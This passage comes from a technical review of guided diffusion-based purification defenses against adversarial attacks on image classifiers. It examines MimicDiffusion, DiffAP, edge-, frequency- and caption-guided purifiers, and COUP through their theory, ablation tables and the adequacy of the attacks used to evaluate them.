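| 20 | 0.42 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

Fixing the draws favors the attacker, since a deployed purifier would draw new noise for each image. With fresh draws, robust accuracy at 100 steps was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. Yuezhang and Wei attribute most of that difference to the attack failing to find good gradients, not to protection from purification. An attacker who can't predict the noise faces this difficulty in practice, so I would treat 23.7% as pessimistic.

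Judging by the table, even a small increase in the leftover perturbation can sharply reduce robust accuracy. Between 100 and 50 steps, the leftover share rises by only 0.07, but robust accuracy falls by 15 percentage points. Yuezhang and Wei found nearly the same relation for three samplers and traced it to the size of the change needed to alter the classifier's answer. They didn't test guided purifiers. If the relation holds for them too, guidance that let through another 7% of the perturbation would also lower robust accuracy by about 15 points.

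They also found support for the pattern in the Gaussian example, where a random perturbation shrank quickly at first during denoising and then hardly at all. They explain that denoising removes the parts of the perturbation that are unlike natural images and leaves those that resemble natural variation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a related result from maps of how purification changes the response to local perturbations. Purification restored the original response in relatively few places and more often weakened or redirected the perturbation.

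These measurements also show why distance from the clean image is a poor test of guidance. In Yuezhang and Wei's experiments, purified images spread out to a radius of about 3.28 when the input was fixed and the random draws varied, but to only 0.24 when the draws were fixed and the inputs varied over a radius of 1.00. So most of the distance between a purified image and the clean one comes from random drift, and very little from the attack. A pull toward x_adv reduces the drift but lets in more of δ, so the purified image can end up closer to the clean image while containing more of the attack.

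### MimicDiffusion's repair

Song and Lai designed MimicDiffusion to denoise as though the guide were the clean image. It starts from pure noise, so the perturbation can enter only through guidance. For that guidance, it replaces squared distance with ℓ1 distance, the sum of absolute differences. The gradient of an absolute difference is +1 or −1, depending only on which of the two values is larger, so a small perturbation rarely changes the gradient when the values are far apart.

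Their Lemma 1 makes this precise for perturbations δ whose entries are all smaller than ξ in size. If x̂ differs from x by more than ξ at every color value, the ℓ1 distances from x̂ to x_adv and to x have the same gradient. To see why, let u = x̂ − x at color value i. The gradient there is the sign of u − δ_i for the distance to x_adv and the sign of u for the distance to x. Both signs are positive if u > ξ and negative if u < −ξ.

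The purifier applies this idea in two guidance terms:

- Long-range guidance lowers the ℓ1 distance between the network's estimate of the finished image and x_adv.
- Short-range guidance does the same after enlarging both images fourfold by bicubic interpolation. Song and Lai intend this to push the images far enough apart for the lemma to apply again.

Both terms act only in the middle of denoising, from 50% to 20% of the steps. On CIFAR-10, with 100 steps, they act from step 50 to step 20.

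The lemma is correct, but its condition almost never holds for a whole image. Song and Lai argue that the condition holds at high noise levels, where x_t is close to Gaussian noise. But on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, with ξ = 0.063, a standard Gaussian value falls within ξ of a given pixel value 3% to 5% of the time, so roughly 90 to 150 of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image would violate the condition even in pure noise.

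A weaker version does hold, because the argument works separately for each color value. The sign is wrong only where x̂ lies between x and x_adv, which in pure noise happens at about 2% of the values under a full-budget attack. This share grows as the image takes shape. If the errors in x̂ were Gaussian, about 12% of the signs would be wrong at a standard deviation of 0.2, and 34% at 0.063. Wherever the sign is wrong, the guidance pulls toward the attacked image at full strength, whereas a squared-distance pull would weaken as the gap closed.

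Changing the distance to ℓ1 also doesn't change the target, since the distance from x_adv is still smallest at x_adv itself. In the Gaussian example, ℓ1 guidance moves x̂ away from the mean m by the full deviation y − m, up to a cap of s·v. Below the cap, x̂ keeps all of the perturbation. Above it, x̂ doesn't depend on δ, by the lemma, but it also doesn't depend on the exact amount of true detail.

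The reasoning behind short-range guidance has a more basic error. Song and Lai call the enlargement non-linear, but bicubic interpolation is linear. It computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby pixels, with weights that depend only on their positions. Writing H for the enlargement,

H(x̂) − H(x_adv) = H(x̂ − x) − H(δ)

so the perturbation goes through the same operation as the content. The enlarged image has 16 times as many pixels, which increases the total distance, but the lemma concerns the difference at each pixel, and interpolation doesn't generally make that larger. The term may still help for another reason. Its gradient combines the signs from neighboring pixels, so a finely patterned perturbation could partly cancel out.

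Song and Lai also tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Guidance | Distance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range only | Squared | 86.42% | 16.7% |
| Long-range only | ℓ1 | 88.39% | 22.78% |
| Short-range only | ℓ1 | 10.80% | 7.10% |
| Both | Squared | 91.03% | 57.07% |
| Both | ℓ1 | 91.30% | 89.10% |
| Both, middle steps only | ℓ1 | 93.30% | 92.60% |

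The lemma applies most directly to long-range guidance, where switching to ℓ1 raised robust accuracy by only six points. Most of the gain came from adding short-range guidance, which on its own left accuracy near chance even on clean images. Song and Lai's theory doesn't explain why. Using both terms also increases the total strength of the guidance, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of guidance from the effect of its strength.

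Restricting guidance to the middle steps is easier to justify, because the final unguided steps can remove some of the perturbation that guidance let back in. The restriction added 3.5 points of robust accuracy, and Song and Lai report that it cut the time to purify one ImageNet image from 268 to 156 seconds.

The full method's reported accuracies are very high:

| Data and classifier | Attack | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
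|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.32% | 92.67% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.66% | 92.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA with EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.5% | 92.00% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 91.93% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 63.53% | 61.35% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 66.92% | 61.53% |

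CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The figures are averages, with a reported spread of about 3 points for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on ImageNet. Song and Lai used the adjoint method to compute gradients for white-box attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the attacks barely lowered accuracy, which could mean that the defense is very strong or that the attacks are very weak. Zhang and colleagues say that Song and Lai's implementation hides the guidance from the attack. If so, the results are weak evidence of robustness. Because MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise, an attacker who simulates it without guidance gets an output that doesn't depend on the input, so the gradient through that simulation is zero.

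### Steering the predicted clean image

Zhang and colleagues propose a different way to guide the denoising in a purifier called DiffAP. The guide is still the raw input, perturbation included. What changes is the image that the guidance acts on. At each step, DiffAP does the following:

1. Compute the network's current prediction of the clean image, x̃, from x_t.
2. At every second step, move x̃ toward x_adv by a gradient step on their mean squared error.
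3. Add completely new noise to x̃ to get the image for the next, lower noise level.

DiffAP guides x̃, the mediator variable, directly. This avoids a problem with GDMP, which compares two separately noised images, so its gradient also contains the difference between the two noise draws. That error grows with the noise level. DiffAP also avoids the mismatch in MimicDiffusion, which computes the gradient at x_t but applies it to x_{t−1}, and it doesn't need to backpropagate the guidance gradient through the network.

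More accurate guidance allows much more noise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, standard accuracy without guidance fell toward 10% as the number of noising steps approached 1,000. With mediator guidance, it stayed close to the classifier's own accuracy throughout. It gradually declined with GDMP's guidance, and MimicDiffusion's type of guidance failed.

The leak is still there. If r is the fraction of the gap that the guided step closes, then

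new x̃ = (1 − r)x̃ + r·x + r·δ

Each guided step mixes the same fraction of the clean image and the perturbation into the prediction. At 1,000 noising steps, the input has a weight of only about 0.006 in the starting image, so almost everything recognizable in the result must have come through this mixing. The new noise and the denoising afterward have to remove the perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the purifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using PGD with 200 iterations and EOT over 5 samples. They also introduced an "asynchronous" attack, in which the attacker simulates 100 noising steps even if the defense uses 1,000. This attack is probably stronger because the input still has a weight of about 0.95 after 100 steps, so useful gradients can flow back through the starting image. All the purifiers below used 100 denoising steps.

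| Purifier | Noising steps | Standard accuracy | PGD with EOT | Asynchronous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 91.21% | 54.10% | 54.10% |
| MimicDiffusion | 1,000 | 85.16% | 83.59% | 59.57% |
| DiffAP | 1,000 | 95.90% | 91.02% | 82.23% |

Under the asynchronous attack, MimicDiffusion's advantage over unguided DiffPure shrank from 29 points to 5. With 100 noising steps, MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy was 43.36%, below DiffPure's, while DiffAP reached 83.01%.

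The new sampler may explain part of DiffAP's lead. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of new noise at each step, robust accuracy rose steadily. More randomness also makes good attack gradients harder to find, so some of this gain may be like the gains that disappeared when Yuezhang and Wei fixed the random draws. But the sampler alone can't explain the lead, because without guidance its best robust accuracy was slightly below that of the standard samplers, and all of them were far below the guided results.

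Whether the attacker knew about the guidance matters more. When Zhang and colleagues varied the noise level, they ran attacks with and without the guidance, and the attacks that included it were stronger. They don't say which kind of attack they used for the comparison in the table.

DiffAP's robustness depended little on the noise added after the last guided step, which is a further reason for caution. With 10 denoising steps, the purifier adds noise up to level 100 after that step and then denoises once more without guidance. With 100 denoising steps, it adds noise only up to level 10, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.044 and the perturbation can be as large as 0.063. If this noise were removing the perturbation, the version with 10 steps should be clearly more robust. The two scored 92.77% and 91.02% under PGD with EOT, a difference within the reported spread. Either the earlier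 denoising easily removes the kind of perturbation used in these tests, or the attacks were too weak to find perturbations that survive purification.

Testing with BPDA would help decide between these explanations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that BPDA works well against simple filters, which barely change images, but poorly against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. Strong guidance toward the input should make a diffusion purifier behave more like a simple filter, making BPDA a tougher test. Zhang and colleagues left out BPDA and AutoAttack because earlier diffusion purifiers had already withstood them.

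## Guiding by edges, frequencies or captions instead of raw pixels

Guidance by pixel distance mixes the same fraction of the content and of the perturbation into the purified image. A defender can avoid this by guiding with a feature φ(x_adv), such as the image's edges, that identifies what the image shows but hardly changes under a small perturbation. The error in the guide is then φ(x + δ) − φ(x) instead of δ.

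The feature should determine the class, and an attacker who knows about it shouldn't be able to change it much within the budget. Probably no feature fully meets both conditions. If one did, the defender could train a classifier on that feature alone and wouldn't need a purifier. In practice, the rest of the content has to come from what survives in the noised image and what the diffusion model learned in training.

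### Edges

Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, guide purification with an edge map, a black-and-white drawing of the outlines in the image. They compute it with the Canny detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. Canny has no learned parameters, so it doesn't have the weaknesses of a trained network. Lei and colleagues preferred edges to text prompts because attackers can manipulate captions.

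Their purifier, OSCP, works on latents, which are compressed versions of images. It calls the diffusion model only once:

1. Encode x_adv as a latent and add noise up to step 200.
2. Compute the Canny edges of x_adv.
3. Give the noisy latent and the edge map to the diffusion model, which estimates the clean latent in a single step.
4. Decode the estimate into an image.

OSCP feeds in the edge map through ControlNet, an add-on network that lets a pretrained diffusion model take an extra picture as input. The model's estimate then depends on the edges, so OSCP needs no separate guidance gradient. OSCP purifies an ImageNet picture in about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 9 seconds for GDMP on the same hardware. Lei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on latents containing adversarial perturbations, so OSCP is partly a form of adversarial training.

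Normally, a one-step model of this kind returns a weighted sum of the noisy latent and the estimated clean latent. Lei and colleagues drop the first term because it contains the perturbation. Their appendix gives its weight as σ²/(t² + σ²). With σ = 0.5, a common setting, the weight is about 0.0006 at step 20 and 0.000006 at step 200, so the term was already negligible. The remaining estimate is also computed from the noisy latent, so the perturbation stays in it unless the network's noise estimate removes it. In tests with PGD at 8/255, dropping the term changed robust accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.2 points, depending on the noise level, and left standard accuracy unchanged.

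Lei and colleagues tested edge control and adversarial fine-tuning separately on 500 ImageNet images, using PGD with 100 iterations at 4/255.

| Edge control | Adversarial fine-tuning | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.0% | 72.4% |
| No | Yes | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Yes | No | 77.0% | 73.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 76.8% | 75.0% |

Edge control raised standard accuracy by 2.0 to 2.8 points, as one would expect if edges restore lost content, and robust accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Both gains are small, at most 14 images. The attack also appears to be preprocessor-blind, since Lei and colleagues treat adaptive attacks separately.

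Lei and colleagues ran the adaptive test with Diff-PGD, which they describe as a leading attack on diffusion purifiers, using 10 iterations at 8/255. OSCP's robust accuracy was 59.0% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 53.8% and 16.6% for DiffPure. But OSCP used 250 noising steps and DiffPure only 100, and the test didn't include a version of OSCP without edges. They also report no attack aimed at the edge map.

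Edges alone don't provide enough information to classify images accurately. The 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* describes two earlier defenses that rely on them. EdgeNetRob trains its classifier on edges, and EdgeGANRob first uses a generative network to fill in the texture. Relying on edges made the models more robust but significantly lowered their accuracy on clean images. OSCP has more information than edges alone, because the noised latent also retains much of the input.

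An attacker can add or remove weak edges more easily than strong ones. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, they can brighten one side of a boundary by 8 levels and darken the other by 8, changing the contrast by 16 levels. A strong outline survives this, but a gray bird may lose its outline against a gray sky. Because Canny's output is binary, an edge close to the detection threshold appears or disappears completely.

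*Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tried to attack the Canny edge detector by training a network to imitate it and computing the perturbation through the imitation. The attack failed against the real detector, and the paper attributes this to Canny's binary output. It also argues that a successful adaptive attack would probably have to damage the image visibly. I don't find this very reassuring, because a binary output has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack can fail even when harmful perturbations exist. *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* (2019) reports that attacks on edge detectors exist and transfer.

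### Frequencies

Any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and color, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, compared clean and attacked versions of 512 ImageNet images, using PGD and AutoAttack on several classifiers. The damage to both amplitude and phase grew fairly steadily with frequency. Forward noising, by contrast, damages every frequency, including the slow waves that the attack had barely affected. Their purifier, FreqPure, therefore restores the slow waves from the input at every denoising step:

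1. Estimate the clean image from x_t.
2. Split the estimate and x_adv into waves with a Fourier transform.
3. Replace the estimate's amplitudes at the lowest frequencies with those of x_adv.
4. At an even smaller set of low frequencies, force the estimate's phases to lie within a fixed range of those of x_adv.
5. Turn the result back into an image and use it, together with x_t, to draw x_{t−1}.

FreqPure constrains phase more loosely, keeping it within a range instead of copying it exactly. Attacks disturb phase at all frequencies, so an exact copy would preserve part of the perturbation. The range leaves the diffusion model some room to correct the phase.

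FreqPure takes very little information from the input this way. In Pei and colleagues' tests, a radius of 3 for amplitude and 2 for phase worked best. On a 32-by-32 image, that covers 25 of the 1,024 frequencies for amplitude and 9 for phase. Because frequencies come in mirrored pairs, FreqPure takes only 13 amplitudes and 4 approximate phases per color channel. That makes 51 numbers from an image with 3,072 color values, enough to describe a few broad patches of color but too few to distinguish a cat from a dog. Most of the content still has to come through the noised starting image.

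If a perturbation were equally strong at all frequencies, the frequencies that FreqPure restores would contain only about 2% of its squared length. But an attacker who knows the defense can concentrate the perturbation on those frequencies. A pattern of wide stripes that uses the full budget of 8/255 can change the amplitude of one wave by about 10 brightness levels, and FreqPure copies this change in full at every step, including the last.

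Pei and colleagues' measurements don't rule out such an attack. They measured amplitude damage as a percentage of the original amplitude, and natural images have much larger amplitudes at low frequencies. By this measure, even a perturbation of equal strength at every frequency would cause more damage at higher ones. Phase behaves similarly, because the same disturbance shifts a strong wave less than a weak one. *MANI-Pure*, which combines FreqPure with frequency-dependent noise, reports that perturbations do concentrate at high frequencies, but this describes attacks with no particular reason to use low ones. Attackers could choose low frequencies, since *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that optimize changes to amplitude or phase directly. An attack on FreqPure's restored frequencies might be weak because it would have so few numbers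 to change, but Pei and colleagues report no test of one.

FreqPure was tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several standard attacks, using Lee and Kim's surrogate gradients. The most useful comparison is with Lee and Kim's unguided purifier, because FreqPure builds on it.

| Attack | Lee and Kim's purifier | FreqPure |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard accuracy) | 90.16% | 92.19% |
| PGD with EOT | 55.82% | 59.39% |
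| AutoAttack | 70.47% | 77.35% |
| BPDA with EOT | 88.40% | 89.07% |

(Pei and colleagues also list DiffPure at 56.84% under PGD with EOT, exactly ten points above the figure Lee and Kim measured. Their standard and AutoAttack figures for DiffPure match Lee and Kim's, so this may be a copying error.)

The gain was larger on ImageNet. Under PGD at 4/255, FreqPure reached 59.77% robust accuracy, compared with 46.59% for Lee and Kim's purifier. DiffPure reached 48.24% at the best of three noise levels, so adding less noise wouldn't have let it match FreqPure. FreqPure's standard accuracy was within a point of both.

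Pei and colleagues also tested the two frequency steps separately, using AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

| Amplitude restored | Phase restored | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.79% | 71.68% |
| Yes | No | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| No | Yes | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Yes | Yes | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Each step raised robust accuracy by about five points. Neither raised standard accuracy on its own, and together they led to only two more clean images being classified correctly, so restored content may not be the main reason for the robust gain. Part of that gain may come from gradients that are harder for an attack to follow, since AutoAttack is a fairly weak test of diffusion purifiers. However, attacked images purified with FreqPure were more similar to the clean originals (0.877) than those purified with DiffPure (0.820), as measured with DINO, a network for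 comparing image content.

### Captions and embeddings

A caption that names the object nearly determines the class when the classes are broad. "A dog on a lawn" identifies the class in CIFAR-10 but fits more than a hundred dog breeds in ImageNet. Singh and Subramanyam (2023), in *Language Guided Adversarial Purification*, caption the input with BLIP, a vision-language model, and condition a latent diffusion model on the caption while it denoises the image. In one of their examples, a perturbation makes the classifier label a truck as a ship, but BLIP's caption still mentions a truck.

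On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Singh and Subramanyam's method had a standard accuracy of about 90%. Its robust accuracy was 71.68% under preprocessor-blind PGD, 62.63% under BPDA and 44.96% under BPDA with EOT. GDMP had scored 79.83% in its own paper's test with BPDA and EOT. Singh and Subramanyam point out that competing purifiers had been trained on CIFAR-10, while theirs used a general-purpose diffusion model. They didn't test a version without captions, so it isn't clear how much the captions helped.

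None of these attacks targeted the caption, and even BPDA's gradient never passes through BLIP. But vision-language models are also easy to attack. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that make these models produce a caption of the attacker's choice. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, found that such an attack succeeded against undefended BLIP in 94% to 98% of cases.

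A wrong caption can be worse than no caption. If BLIP describes a truck as a ship, the diffusion model may turn the noisy truck into a convincing ship. The classifier would then correctly label the new image as a ship, so the attacker would succeed without having to fool the classifier.

CoDefend, a defense for vision-language models proposed by Zhu and colleagues, gives the diffusion model the attacked image and a fixed text instruction to remove adversarial noise while preserving the original details. An attacker can't change the instruction through the image, but the instruction doesn't describe what the image shows, so the model has to get that information from the attacked image. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images to teach it which parts to keep. A separate language model adds a protective prefix to the user's question.

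In one test, CoDefend was trained on a single attack, BARD, and evaluated on others. Under the caption attack on BLIP, accuracy in answering questions about the images was 53.54% without a defense, 74.80% with DiffPure and 88.98% with CoDefend's image purifier. Adding the prefix lowered CoDefend's accuracy to 82.68%. Both purifiers reduced the attack's success rate to zero. These results show that CoDefend preserves content better than DiffPure, but they don't show that it resists an attacker who knows about it, because the attacks targeted the undefended models.

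*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses the meaning of an image to guide purification, but defends against a different threat, backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model gives a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. SemPurify first uses a tagging model to extract tags ("church", "tower", "sky") and an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image in more detail. It then blurs the image to disrupt the trigger, and a diffusion model restores it, guided by the tags and the embedding.

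Yu and colleagues compared the two guides on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the results for two triggers, a pixel patch (BadNet) and a faint cartoon blended into the whole image (Semantic Blended). Attack success is the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

| Trigger | Guide | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success | Accuracy on triggered images |
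|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch | Embedding | 83.21% | 1.07% | 83.36% |
| Pixel patch | Tags | 68.84% | 0.16% | 69.22% |
| Pixel patch | Both | 83.18% | 0.99% | 83.18% |
| Blended cartoon | Embedding | 73.42% | 6.96% | 72.58% |
| Blended cartoon | Tags | 56.78% | 0.31% | 60.22% |
| Blended cartoon | Both | 79.36% | 6.11% | 77.65% |

Tags alone let almost none of the trigger through but lost much of the content. The more detailed embedding preserved the content but let more of the trigger through, which is the same trade-off as in pixel guidance.

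The low success rates don't carry over to adversarial examples. The attacker designs a backdoor trigger to activate the tampered classifier, so it has no particular effect on the tagging model. In one example, a trigger made the classifier label a church as a dog, but the tagging model only added two harmless tags, neither of which mentioned a dog. Yu and colleagues assume that the tagging model is trustworthy and report no attack on it. An attacker who could compute gradients through it might change the tags or the embedding directly.

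### Relations between patches

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks at how the parts of an image relate to each other. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. The network's attention weights measure how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. In a clean picture of a roll of tape, the network reconstructed one hole mainly from a similar hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack, it relied on distant, unrelated patches, and its reconstructions got worse.

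Ideally, the purifier would restore the attention weights of the clean image, but the defender doesn't have them. AMRM-Pure instead changes the input in small steps that lower the reconstruction error L_rec:

x ← clip( x − λ · sign ∇L_rec(x) )

This is PGD with a different goal, and it needs no diffusion model. The justification is a theorem that large changes in attention imply a large reconstruction error. A low error therefore limits how far the attention weights can have moved, but it doesn't guarantee that they match those of the clean image or that the predicted class is right. An attacker could look for a perturbation that fools the classifier and still leaves the patches easy to reconstruct.

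Dou and colleagues tested AMRM-Pure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD with 200 iterations and EOT over 20 samples. The version without diffusion reached 40.53% robust accuracy, close to the 42.20% they list for DiffPure with a larger classifier. A second version, based on a masked diffusion model, reached 50.57%, and fine-tuning that model with a classification loss raised this to 62.13%.

Dou and colleagues say they computed exact gradients through the purifier, which would normally make this a strong adaptive test. But the update uses the sign function, whose exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wherever clipping has no effect, the exact gradient of each purification step is therefore the identity, the same approximation that BPDA makes. Unless the attack used a smoother substitute for the sign, its gradients contained no information about how to manipulate the relations between patches.

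## Steering by the classifier's own confidence

Pixel distances, edges and captions all come from the attacked image, so each can carry part of the attack into the purified one. COUP (classifier-confidence guided purification) instead steers by the confidence of the classifier that will label the result, without comparing the image to the input. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who built DiffAP.) They argue that keeping an image close to the attacked input may stop it from escaping the region where the classifier errs.

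### Three requirements and one update

Ideally, the purifier would turn x_adv into an image r(x_adv) that the classifier assigns to the true class with high probability. The defender can't optimize this directly, because the true label is unknown. COUP uses a substitute, the label that the classifier currently gives to the image being purified. This leads to three requirements:

1. The purified image should have a high likelihood p(r(x_adv)), which helps to remove the perturbation.
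2. The classifier's highest class probability, max_y p(y | r(x_adv)), should be high, which helps to preserve the information needed for classification.
3. The distance ‖r(x_adv) − x_adv‖ should be limited, which prevents large changes in content.

The quality of the substitute label depends on the classifier, and Zhang and colleagues argue that classifiers are more reliable where training images are dense. Their appendix considers a point on the boundary between two classes, where the correct probability is ½. A classifier that learns from n examples per class estimates this probability with an error roughly proportional to 1/√(n·p(x)), so the error shrinks as the density p(x) grows. By the same argument, the classifier is least reliable at the start of purification, when the image is still x_adv and its density is low.

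COUP meets the first two requirements by adding the gradient of the classifier's log-confidence to the score. In small steps, the update is

x_{t−1} ≈ x_t + β_t · ( ½x_t + score + λ∇log max_y p(y | x_t) ) + √β_t · noise

The weight λ is the guidance scale. Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance steers toward a class the user requested, using a classifier trained on noisy images. COUP uses an ordinary classifier and steers toward whichever class it rates most likely at each step. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs further training.

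COUP also omits forward noising. It treats x_adv as if it were the noisy image at level t* and starts denoising from there. Zhang and colleagues object to forward noise because it can change the image's content, and they show an example in which DiffPure turned a frog into a bird. They add that the reverse process already supplies plenty of noise. Nie and colleagues had concluded that noise matters in both directions, but Zhang and colleagues think the earlier work shows only that a purifier needs random noise somewhere. In their tests, omitting the forward noise made even the unguided purifier more robust.

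The Gaussian example from the discussion of pixel guidance suggests that leaving out the initial noise changes little on average. With a perfect denoiser, starting from the unnoised input multiplies the share of the perturbation that remains by 1/√ᾱ_t, or about 1.06 at t* = 0.1. The purifier therefore keeps slightly more of the attack and loses one source of randomness. A real network may behave differently, because the image has much less noise than the network was trained to handle, and it could remove fine texture as if it were noise. In Zhang and colleagues' pictures, the unguided version loses texture and one wing of an airplane.

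### What λ = 1 means

The most robust setting in Zhang and colleagues' tests was λ = 1, which has a simple interpretation. With a fixed class y as the condition, the Bayes' rule formula for guidance reads

∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y)

The left-hand side is the score plus guidance at λ = 1. The purifier therefore moves toward images that are probable for class y, as a diffusion model trained only on that class would.

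In COUP, this holds only approximately. Exact guidance at noise level t requires a classifier that gives correct probabilities for images with that much noise, but COUP's classifier was trained on clean images. The predicted class can also change during the run. If the classifier first labels a truck as a ship, COUP starts by sampling from its approximation of p(x | ship).

### How far the image can move

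The third requirement has no term in the update. COUP limits the distance only through t*, and Proposition 2 in the paper bounds it:

‖r(x) − x‖ ≤ γ(C_s + C_p) + (e^γ − 1)C_x + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · ‖ε‖

Here γ is half the total of β over the run, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and the constants C_s, C_p and C_x are upper limits on the score, the classifier's gradient and the image, respectively. Every term is zero at t* = 0 and grows with t*, so a shorter run has a smaller bound on the change. The bound is for λ = 1. For other values, C_p must be multiplied by λ, so stronger guidance can move the image further in the same time.

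This guarantee is much too loose to ensure that an image keeps its label. At t* = 0.1, γ is about 0.055. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖ε‖ is about 55, which makes the noise term alone about 19 on the model's pixel scale of −1 to 1. The longest perturbation within a budget of 8/255 is about 3.5 long on that scale. Zhang and colleagues also use the bound to argue against forward noise, which would double ‖ε‖, but a larger bound doesn't mean that images move further.

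### Climbing toward the boundary

Zhang and colleagues' main argument for guidance is that denoising alone can move an image into the wrong class when classes overlap. Denoising moves an image toward higher density, whatever the class. If the classes are well separated, each has its own density peak, and moving toward the nearest one usually also raises the classifier's confidence. If they overlap, the highest density can lie on the boundary between them. Denoising then pulls images toward the boundary, where a little random noise can push them across.

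Their toy example has two equally common classes on a line, N(−0.5, 1) and N(0.5, 1). The classes are so close that their combined density has a single peak at zero, exactly on the boundary. At x = 0.2, which belongs on the positive side, the combined score is

−0.2 + 0.5 · tanh(0.1) ≈ −0.15

and points toward the boundary. The gradient of the classifier's log-confidence is

1/(1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45

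and points away from it. At λ = 1, the sum is 0.30, which is exactly the score of the positive class on its own. Any λ above about one third is enough to reverse the direction of the combined gradient at this point.

Proposition 1 generalizes the example. Suppose a point starts at x_0 > 0 and moves under a drift plus random noise. If the guided drift f_1 is greater than the unguided drift f_0 for all x > 0, and f_0 increases with x, then guidance lowers the probability that the point ever crosses zero. Zhang and colleagues apply this result to two symmetric Gaussian classes with guidance from the true classifier, whose gradient is always positive for x > 0.

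The proposition's second condition fails in the paper's toy example, where the unguided drift is proportional to −0.5x + 0.5 · tanh(0.5x), which decreases as x grows. The proof also omits the current position x from the update, and correcting this makes the condition unnecessary. With steps of size Δ, it is enough that x + f_0(x)Δ increases with x, which holds for any smooth drift if the steps are small. If both paths receive the same noise, the guided path then never falls behind the unguided one, so it can't cross unless the unguided path does.

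It is less clear how much the argument matters for photographs. The undefended classifier labels 96.09% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the ten classes overlap very little. Zhang and colleagues write in their appendix that when classes are well separated, raising the density usually has a similar effect to raising the classifier's confidence. Guidance might still help with images that noise has moved into an ambiguous region, but the highest density is unlikely to lie on a class boundary.

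### The toy test with an unreliable classifier

Zhang and colleagues simulated the toy example 100,000 times, starting from 0.2 with t* = 0.1 and values of λ from 0 to 10. They counted how often the point ended below zero. To imitate a vulnerable classifier, they added a ripple to its probabilities:

p(y = 1 | x) = p_1(x) / ( p_0(x) + p_1(x) + c · sin(100x)/100 )

Here p_0 and p_1 are the class densities, and c sets the size of the ripple. Guidance generally reduced label flips when c was zero or small. When c was large, the classifier was untrustworthy and guidance did not reliably help, so the defender had to choose λ carefully.

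Without the ripple, a rough calculation with COUP's noise schedule gives a flip probability of about 28% at λ = 0, 25% at λ = 1 and 7% at λ = 10. The weight that worked best on photographs, λ = 1, has only a small effect here because the run is short and random noise dominates it.

The ripple shows that an accurate classifier can still give poor guidance. At x = 0.2 and c = 1, it changes the predicted probability by less than one percentage point. But because it oscillates quickly, its contribution to the gradient can be about three times as large as the correct guidance, in either direction. Noise in the reverse process averages out much of this when c is small. Ordinary image classifiers have a similar weakness, since a small perturbation can completely change their prediction. An attacker can also search for inputs where the gradient is misleading, whereas the toy ripple is fixed in advance.

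### When the attacker's class is in the lead

The toy test always starts on the correct side of the boundary, whereas an adversarial example against the bare classifier starts on the wrong side. The toy problem is symmetric, so Proposition 1 also applies with the sides exchanged, and guidance helps preserve whichever label the classifier currently rates as more likely, even if it is the attacker's. If the true class is positive but the attacker has moved the point to −0.2, the probability that it crosses back is about 28% without guidance, 25% at λ = 1 and 7% at λ = 10.

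COUP is particularly exposed to this because it doesn't add noise first, so its first guidance gradient comes from the classifier's response to x_adv itself, which the attacker controls completely. The perturbation only has to determine the leading class for long enough that the guidance and the diffusion model can then build an image of that class, even if the perturbation's own pixel pattern doesn't survive.

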